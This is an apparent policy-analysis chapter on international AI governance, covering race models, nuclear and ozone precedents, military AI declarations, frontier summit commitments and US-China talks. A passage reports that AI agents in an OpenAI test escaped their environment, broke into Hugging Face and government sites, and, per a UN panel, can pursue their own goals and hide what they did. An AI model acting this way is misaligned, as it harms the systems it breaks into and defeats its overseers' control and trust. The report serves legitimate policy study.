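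Another difficulty is that AI is worth having even without a rival. Apart from the risk, the two-state model gives both states the same payoff whether they race together or hold back. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 points each if there is no risk of disaster, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe. The risk has to exceed about 13% before both would prefer safety, although disaster in that game strikes each player separately. A government that expects large economic benefits from AI and little danger faces no dilemma, because it wants to go ahead anyway.

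*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can vary their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If they keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year instead. Both do better by slowing down only if racing brings a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. The threshold is that high because the companies in this model lose only their future profits in a disaster.

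In the model, companies always race when the risk is low and always show restraint when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can be stable, because each company has reason to do what the other is doing. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a company that can hide a new AI model for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, inspectors who see only released models would miss the hidden ones that make restraint harder to sustain.

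*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier, so a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could partly replace inspections.

### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

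In the nuclear case, rivals cooperated quickly on some shared dangers and slowly on others. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line between their governments. They signed the partial test ban that August, partly because fallout from their tests was contaminating the milk their own citizens drank. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Yet the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak of about 70,000 in 1986.

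In the model's terms, giving up missiles reduces a side's advantage A, while a direct line for messages does not. For more than two decades, fear of a common disaster was not enough to make the superpowers give up missiles. This suggests that governments that fear an AI catastrophe will agree on warnings and crisis contacts well before they agree to limit training.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on a treaty to protect it, the Montreal Protocol, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Every UN member eventually joined, and production of CFCs almost ended.

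The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. The benefits would have exceeded $1 trillion even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs. The United States therefore faced no trust dilemma, because cutting CFCs was its best choice whatever other countries did. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and its members later paid for poorer countries to switch away from CFCs.

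Frontier AI lacks two conditions that helped governments restrict CFCs. Chemical companies could sell substitutes that worked in refrigerators, but no developer can yet offer an equally capable model that everyone accepts as safe. Scientists could also measure ozone and chlorine in the atmosphere, whereas nobody can measure how close the world is to losing control of an AI system. The ozone case still shows that governments will act before the evidence is complete when the possible loss is large and acting costs little.

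### Whether leaders think the risk is shared

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, now both talk about common dangers. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, they signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm. Chinese President Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, by Xiao at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls AI safety one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation is still possible. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had to reduce AI's risks together while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

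President Trump has been less consistent. A few days after the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, he explained his reluctance to do more with China by saying, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports that Trump described a race with a winner, a loser and no second place. He would not describe it that way if he believed that the winner might lose everything too.

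Official statements about human control are weak evidence because governments sacrifice nothing by signing them. A government that signs one acknowledges the danger but does not say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is or what it would give up to avoid one.

Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of a very severe outcome. These are opinions about an event with no precedent. In the two-state model, a state that estimates the probability at 15% will match the other state's restraint if it considers catastrophe at least seven times as bad as winning is good. The catastrophe must be at least 20 times as bad if the estimate is 5%, and 100 times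 if it is 1%.

For human extinction, even the condition of 100 times seems easy to meet. Someone who takes the danger seriously can therefore favour restraint even when the probability is quite low. But leaders may leave the danger out of their plans because they consider the probability too small or too speculative, as most people do with asteroid strikes.

A government that is worried about a race may still join one if its rival is confident. Suppose one state believes the high probabilities in the table's top row and its rival believes the low ones in the middle row. The rival will race whatever the worried state does. The worried state then expects −30 if it holds back and −25 if it races, so it races too, even though it thinks the race is very dangerous. Persuading only the worried state of the danger would therefore achieve little.

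A state may also think that the danger comes from its rival. If each believes that its own racing has a 0.02 probability of causing catastrophe and its rival's has a 0.20 probability, each expects to gain 8 by racing alone, and both will race. This belief has some basis, because a careful developer is probably safer than a reckless one, and a developer with a large lead has time to be careful. But at least one of the two states must be wrong about which is safer, and both may be overconfident about themselves.

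Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that perceptions are changing in favour of a moratorium. They cite open letters from scientists and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The letters and polls show concern among researchers and the public, but they are less informative about the few officials whose estimate of p would decide the matter.

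### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and, without instructions from its staff, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited but that many observers called it a "warning shot". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that OpenAI later confirmed its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, the financial regulator. The argument from shared risk requires this kind of harm to one's own country, since an American company's agents had reached American government sites.

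The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, made the Hugging Face breach the subject of its first thematic brief in September. According to the panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions that researchers had warned about occurred together in a real system: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", because a local failure could spread across borders.

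The panel draws two lessons, which have different implications for diplomacy. One is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. A government could conclude from this that it can keep racing as long as its own laboratories are more careful. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If that is right, even a careful country is in danger. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but says that uncertainty about whether one will happen is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

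American officials reacted quickly, though mostly by asking questions. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley issued a list of 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to ban superintelligence (80,000 Hours, *'Warning shots' for AI*).

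The law had not required OpenAI to disclose the breach. Booth explains that the new state laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The White House responded in late September with a voluntary accord on company audits. Görgen points out that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

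Industry also organised against stricter rules. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days of the disclosure, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the government not to ban models with published weights. Such models were then three to six months behind the ones that carried out the attack.

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI regulation in May, before the incident, and agreed to start talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That month, White House officials were saying that a powerful new Anthropic model, Mythos, made a channel with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Washington and Beijing announced their agreement on a channel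 two months after the incident. The breach may have given the talks some urgency or helped to make incidents their focus, but it did not start them. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes a September summit without major breakthroughs.

### Warnings from the battlefield

Reports that armies were using autonomous weapons had even less effect on the talks in Geneva. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The experts said it could attack without a data link to an operator. They did not establish that it had chosen its targets alone, and the manufacturer said that a human makes that decision. Nine months later the CCW's review conference ended without agreement on binding controls. There have since been many more reports of drones finishing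 attacks by themselves in the war in Ukraine, but states have still not agreed on a treaty.

The people under attack in Libya were fighters in another country's civil war, so the governments that could block a treaty had no new reason to fear for their own citizens. The reports may even have made the weapons more attractive by suggesting that they worked. In the model, such news raises A and leaves L near zero.

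The breach at Hugging Face gave governments a reason to fear losing control of AI, but it also demonstrated a hacking ability that their intelligence agencies would like to have. Whether such an incident leads to restraint depends on whether the danger or the ability impresses leaders more. The Cuban missile crisis killed few people, but it convinced Kennedy and Khrushchev that they had nearly destroyed their own countries, and no AI incident has yet had that effect on leaders.

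## Political declarations and voluntary commitments

Governments that refuse to sign a treaty will often sign a declaration. Since 2023 they have produced a steady supply of declarations on military AI and frontier models, and the companies that build the models have signed some as well. All of these texts are soft law, so nobody breaks a legal duty by ignoring them. Supporters hope that soft law will do one or more of the following:

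- state a norm, so that others can criticise a government or company that departs from it
- build habits, such as testing a system before using it
- prepare a treaty by working out its wording in advance
- take the place of a treaty that governments will not accept.

Soft law can prepare the way for a treaty, as it did in nuclear safety. In January 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on what a country should tell its neighbours after a release of radioactive material. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad for two days. The guidelines had not made notification routine, but diplomats used them as a draft for a binding convention on early notification, which governments adopted that September. Soft law can also take a treaty's place. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have coordinated their limits on missile exports since 1987 without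 any legal obligation to one another.

### Declarations on military AI

The United States published a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and a final version that November. States that endorse it agree that they should conduct legal reviews of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version does not. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

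The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's document in The Hague in February 2023. About as many endorsed the second summit's document in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

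REAIM's A Coruña document, *Pathways to Action*, would have required little of the states that did not sign it. It contains 21 recommendations for governments, companies and others to follow "as applicable". Some are practical, such as appointing an official responsible for military AI, keeping records that help investigators reconstruct a decision, and arranging crisis communications. But the document sets no dates and requires no reports, and many of the recommendations are only that states "consider" or "encourage" something.

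One of the clearest principles is that "AI-enabled decision support systems should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It would not have ruled out the AI-generated target lists that the United States used against Iran about three weeks later, because people still selected each target and the principle does not specify how closely they must check a list.

According to Geopolitechs' summary, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang believes Washington wants to protect its lead and avoid writing rules with rivals, while Beijing finds "responsible use" vague and fears that the rules would favour countries that are already ahead. Jin adds that neither could verify the other's compliance. This problem justifies caution about a treaty, but it is a weak reason to refuse this document, since a state loses little if its rival breaks a promise to consider risk assessments. Jin also writes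 for an official Chinese newspaper and is interpreting American motives from outside.

The drop in support does not mean that governments lost interest in military AI. Bruun and colleagues report that two months before the summit, 167 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea had also sponsored. The resolution committed them to little more than the Geneva exchange of June 2026. The United States, which had launched its own declaration two years earlier, was one of five states to vote against it. American objections therefore seem to have had less to do with how strict a text was than with who was organising it. A new administration had also taken office between the declaration and the vote.

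### The frontier AI summits

The declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit described dangers but did not require governments to take specific action on them. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept a role in identifying the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China did not sign the separate Seoul Declaration but did sign at the following summit, in Paris.

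Sixteen companies also made promises in Seoul, and these were much more precise. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks and setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

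The Paris summit did little to follow this up. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes presentations on company safety frameworks taking place in hotels around the city because they had no place at the summit itself. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that fifty-eight countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and also cited national security. A government may therefore refuse to sign a declaration because it finds the text too weak, as well as because it finds it too strict.

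The United States and the United Kingdom returned at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 governments endorsed a broad declaration, and companies separately committed to sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These commitments are useful but have little to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

President Macron hosted the latest attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026, a week before the CCW's review conference. Governments and companies signed the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the next day, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the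 United Kingdom, but no longer included the company Sakana AI. Only the Dutch text names verification as an urgent priority.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Developers agree to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

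Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The voluntary text goes further on this point than the Council of Europe's binding treaty, which mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available. The promise would apply to an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

| Text | Addressed to | Deadline | What signatories must publish | Support | Stayed out |
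|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | States | None | Nothing specific | More than 50 states | Russia, China |
| REAIM, 2023 | States and others | None | Nothing specific | About 60 states | Russia (not invited) |
| REAIM, 2024 | States and others | None | Nothing specific | About 60 states | China |
| REAIM, 2026 | States and others | None | Nothing specific | 35 states | United States, China |
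| Bletchley, 2023 | States | None | Nothing specific | 28 countries and the EU | Russia (not invited) |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies | February 2025 | A safety framework | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Paris summit, 2025 | States | None | Nothing specific | 58 countries | United States, United Kingdom |
| Paris Call, 2026 | States and companies | None | Non-sensitive test results | 6 states and 10 companies at first | United States, China, Google, Meta |

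Support for the REAIM documents shrank. The texts from the frontier AI summits show no such trend, because each summit produced a different document for a different group. Hosts like to announce something new, which leaves less time for checking old promises. This affected even the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a voluntary reporting form for AI companies. Officials updated the form in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no mention of the process in the texts that G7 leaders adopted a month later.

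### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

Because the Seoul commitments had a deadline and required a public document, outsiders could check whether companies had met them. Days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies had fallen short in some way, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

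Compliance later improved, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral was nevertheless among the first to sign the Paris Call.

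*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the 12 published frameworks promised against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it oversees the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and up to 100% if it set out the practice in full. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

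Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores were due in large part to choices that other companies had shown to be avoidable.

The most important finding about the Seoul commitments is that every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. A promise to stop at a threshold means little if nobody else can tell when the company has reached it. The frameworks also scored poorly on measures to reduce the risk of loss of control, with a median of 6%.

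These scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company would do well with an impressive document that everyone ignored and badly with a vague one, however careful its engineers were. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is demanding for a young industry. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

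In one reported case, xAI broke its word by releasing its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing test results, which it had promised in its framework to share. Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded thresholds in an earlier draft of the framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at conduct more directly, but for pledges that companies began making to the US government in 2023. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff.

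Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep security measures secret. But governments had set up no way to check those measures confidentially, so the public cannot tell whether a company that scored zero is protecting its weights.

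### Promises that a company can rewrite

Declarations about the use of autonomous weapons need the agreement of governments because armies own and control the weapons. Companies control frontier models, so a government can ask them for promises directly, without waiting for a parliament to ratify anything. Companies can also sign when their own government will not, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did with the Paris Call.

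The disadvantage of a voluntary commitment is that a company can change it alone. A state that wants to leave the CCW has to wait a year, while a company can replace its safety framework immediately. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies also define the risks, choose the tests, and do not have to justify their decisions in any forum.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sees companies moving from general principles to specific requirements for testing and release. That may be true of their internal practice, but Stelling and colleagues compared successive frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some promises had become vaguer:

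- xAI had promised to let outside experts test its safeguards. Six months later it said only that it "may" give them access to unredacted documents.
- Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI speeding up research to, for example, twice its pace in 2020–24. The new version refers only to "historical rates".
- Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

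The last change makes some sense, because holding back a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But it can also lead companies to lower their standards together. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each release carries 10% more risk than the rival's last one. After ten such releases, the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1^10) its starting level.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation, so outsiders could at least judge its reasons, which they could not do for xAI or Google DeepMind. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for a company whose competitors do not pause. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise a threshold instead of openly breaking its promise.

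Governments can make such promises harder to abandon. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and the developer must publish a justification for any significant change to that framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for California's strictest rules, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's code of practice also requires frameworks. However, these rules give companies a new reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

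Private security companies, which also have dangerous capabilities, offer another model for voluntary commitments. Many of them signed a code of conduct in 2010, and three years later governments, companies and campaigners set up an association to monitor it. The US State Department then made membership a condition of some of its contracts, so a company that left the association would lose business. Governments could set similar conditions when they buy AI. US policy currently does nearly the opposite by penalising AI suppliers that keep restricting how the government uses their products.

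### Does soft law delay binding law?

Critics worry that soft law crowds out treaties. A government under pressure to act can sign a declaration and say it has acted. Diplomats who might have drafted a treaty work on the next declaration instead, and its weak wording becomes the starting point for later talks. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, which mentions both the Political Declaration and REAIM, includes a version of this concern, the view that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive efforts.

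The group of states ready to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons grew substantially between 2025 and 2026. Support should have stalled after 2023 if declarations had satisfied governments. Russia endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor the REAIM documents, so they cannot have diverted it from a treaty. The United States offered optional guidelines instead of a protocol, but it could have vetoed a protocol without offering anything.

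Soft law may have had more effect on the treaty's less determined supporters, such as France and Germany. Both might have been cautious anyway, but having a respectable alternative made it easier for them to ask for less than a full treaty in November 2026.

In frontier AI, voluntary commitments have sometimes led to law. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments that 16 AI firms made at the AI Seoul Summit, but said that formal regulation would have to back them up (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Within 18 months, both the EU's code and California's law required safety frameworks like those the companies had promised. Companies still write much of the standard by which regulators judge them, a weakness carried over from the commitments.

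In the United States, the 2023 White House pledges were supposed to last until federal regulation replaced them, which never happened. The pledges may have made Congress feel less urgency, but its divisions and industry lobbying are enough to explain the lack of regulation. Tanner and colleagues note that the June 2026 executive order on early access to models does not mention testing. Other voluntary agreements, which five leading developers have signed with a centre at the Commerce Department, do provide for it.

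Weakening a document does not guarantee that the leading powers will sign it. Soft law is usually defended as the only option available. This is largely true if the alternative is a binding agreement that includes the United States, but by 2026 the United States was also rejecting many voluntary texts. Supporters of a treaty should therefore be reluctant to give up a negotiating mandate in exchange for a declaration, since they may get neither the treaty nor the signatures.

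Where no mandate is available, a voluntary text takes little effort and can still prepare for one. The Paris Call's signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify AI incidents and in sharing information about serious ones. If they write this down in enough detail, with reporting deadlines, governments will have a draft ready in case an accident makes them willing to accept a duty to report. The 1985 nuclear guidelines became a convention in 20 months, though hardly anyone outside the IAEA had a reason to care about them for the first 15, before the Chernobyl accident.

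## Narrow agreements between the United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (*Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

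The English text of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording and lists it among the meeting's "common understandings". China also issued a main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one. In China's main readout, the presidents "stressed" the need for human control. It omits two points that appear in both other texts, on addressing the risks of AI systems and on developing military AI prudently, so the nuclear commitment is the only one of the three on AI risk that appears in every version.

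The presidents signed nothing, and each government published its own account of the conversation. The statement is therefore soft law, and either country could abandon it without giving notice.

### How the statement came about

Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022 to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to match it.

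Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions.

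Official talks on nuclear arms also stalled after the two governments briefly resumed them in November 2023, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* says the Lima statement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long argued its arsenal is too small for such talks. In 2024 China had about 500 warheads and the United States about 5,000. China could accept a sentence about who decides to launch these weapons without giving up that argument, because the sentence does not affect how many either side may have.

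### What the statement leaves out

The statement covers the decision but not the information a leader bases it on. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data might make fewer mistakes, but the ones it made might be more convincing.

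Even a very good warning system would mostly produce false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

A president who knew only that the system detected 99% of attacks might assume that the alarm was almost certainly real, and could order a launch within minutes. A human would still have controlled the decision throughout, as would be the case if an AI system listed the options and recommended one. The 2022 pledge mentions "informing" decisions, so the United States had already promised more than it affirmed in Lima.

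The statement also has no verification mechanism, and adding one would be hard. Inspectors would need to see how a launch order travels from the president to the missile crews, which is among each country's most closely guarded secrets. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, is not a party to the statement.

### Why the two governments could agree

The Lima statement needed only two governments to agree, whereas in the weapons talks any of 128 could block a CCW protocol. The statement concerned one act that everyone can recognise, so nobody had to decide whether it covered weapons such as the Phalanx. Neither country gave up a weapon or a piece of software, and both would suffer terribly if a computer started a nuclear war by mistake.

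In the two-state model, automating a launch risks an enormous catastrophe for an advantage close to zero, so each side does best not to automate, whatever its rival does. The lack of verification then matters much less, because neither side has much to gain by cheating.

One possible advantage of automating nuclear launch is that a country could still retaliate if a surprise attack killed its leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order if the leadership died, although it left the last step to officers in a bunker. Such a system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, perhaps because it also reassured Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch in haste.

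All these features were present in Lima, so the case cannot show which were necessary. The 2023 episode hints that it may matter whether the armies want the weapons. Both armies wanted autonomous weapons, and if the newspaper's account of the plan was right, the presidents dropped that part and kept the nuclear part.

### Whether the promise was empty

Sceptics say the two presidents promised not to do something that neither intended to do, and good evidence supports them. The United States had publicly held the same policy since 2022, and GZERO Media notes that the Biden administration had issued its own prohibition a month before Lima. China's Communist Party keeps very tight control of its nuclear forces and seems unlikely to hand that control to software.

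But intentions can change. Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter, and in 2019 two American strategists argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI-based system of its own because faster missiles were leaving leaders less time to decide. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards a posture of launching its missiles before incoming ones land, which would put Chinese leaders under similar time pressure. States may find it easier to renounce automated launch while none of them has it, as with blinding lasers.

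A promise to another country may also last a little longer than a domestic policy. Tanner and colleagues report that President Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI in June 2026. He did not need anyone's agreement to do so. Abandoning the Lima statement would be just as legal, but China could object, and officials who opposed automation could cite the promise in internal arguments.

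Supporters also hoped that the statement would lead to further steps. It led to none over the next year and a half, so the sceptics were right about its immediate effect. Its value depends mainly on whether later leaders treat it as binding.

### The talks under Trump

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|--|--|--|
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea | No government dialogue |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold talks |
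| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military operations, by the American account |

The May agreement had little substance. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. China announced the dialogue in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching American statement at the time. The Wire China cites unconfirmed American reports that the agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

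In September both governments published texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that match closely except in their name for the technology. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the White House told reporters that both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with one government's account of a joint agreement.

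That caution applies to the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. The Trump administration does not appear to have repeated the Lima sentence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced something broader the next day. AsiaOne's Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains two versions of the announcement: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

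The first version could rule out the Harpy, since choosing which radar to destroy is a military decision. The second would allow it and almost every other autonomous weapon, as long as a general had ordered the operation. A nuclear strike is a major operation, so both versions include the substance of the Lima statement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. On the day Bessent described it, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

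Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, which gave them an opportunity to bring Russia into the nuclear pledge. The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts as the declaration's other subjects, but not AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

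It matters who conducts these talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats and science officials ran the first AI dialogue, but trade negotiators now do most of the coordination. Trade teams are a practical choice because they meet often and know each other. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, and either government could withhold cooperation on AI to win concessions on those issues. Trade negotiators also have no authority over the armed forces, so a Treasury secretary is an unusual choice to announce a rule for military operations.

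### Which frontier AI commitments are similar

| Commitment | Is the act clear? | What each side gives up | Is cheating a problem? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Almost nothing | Little to gain |
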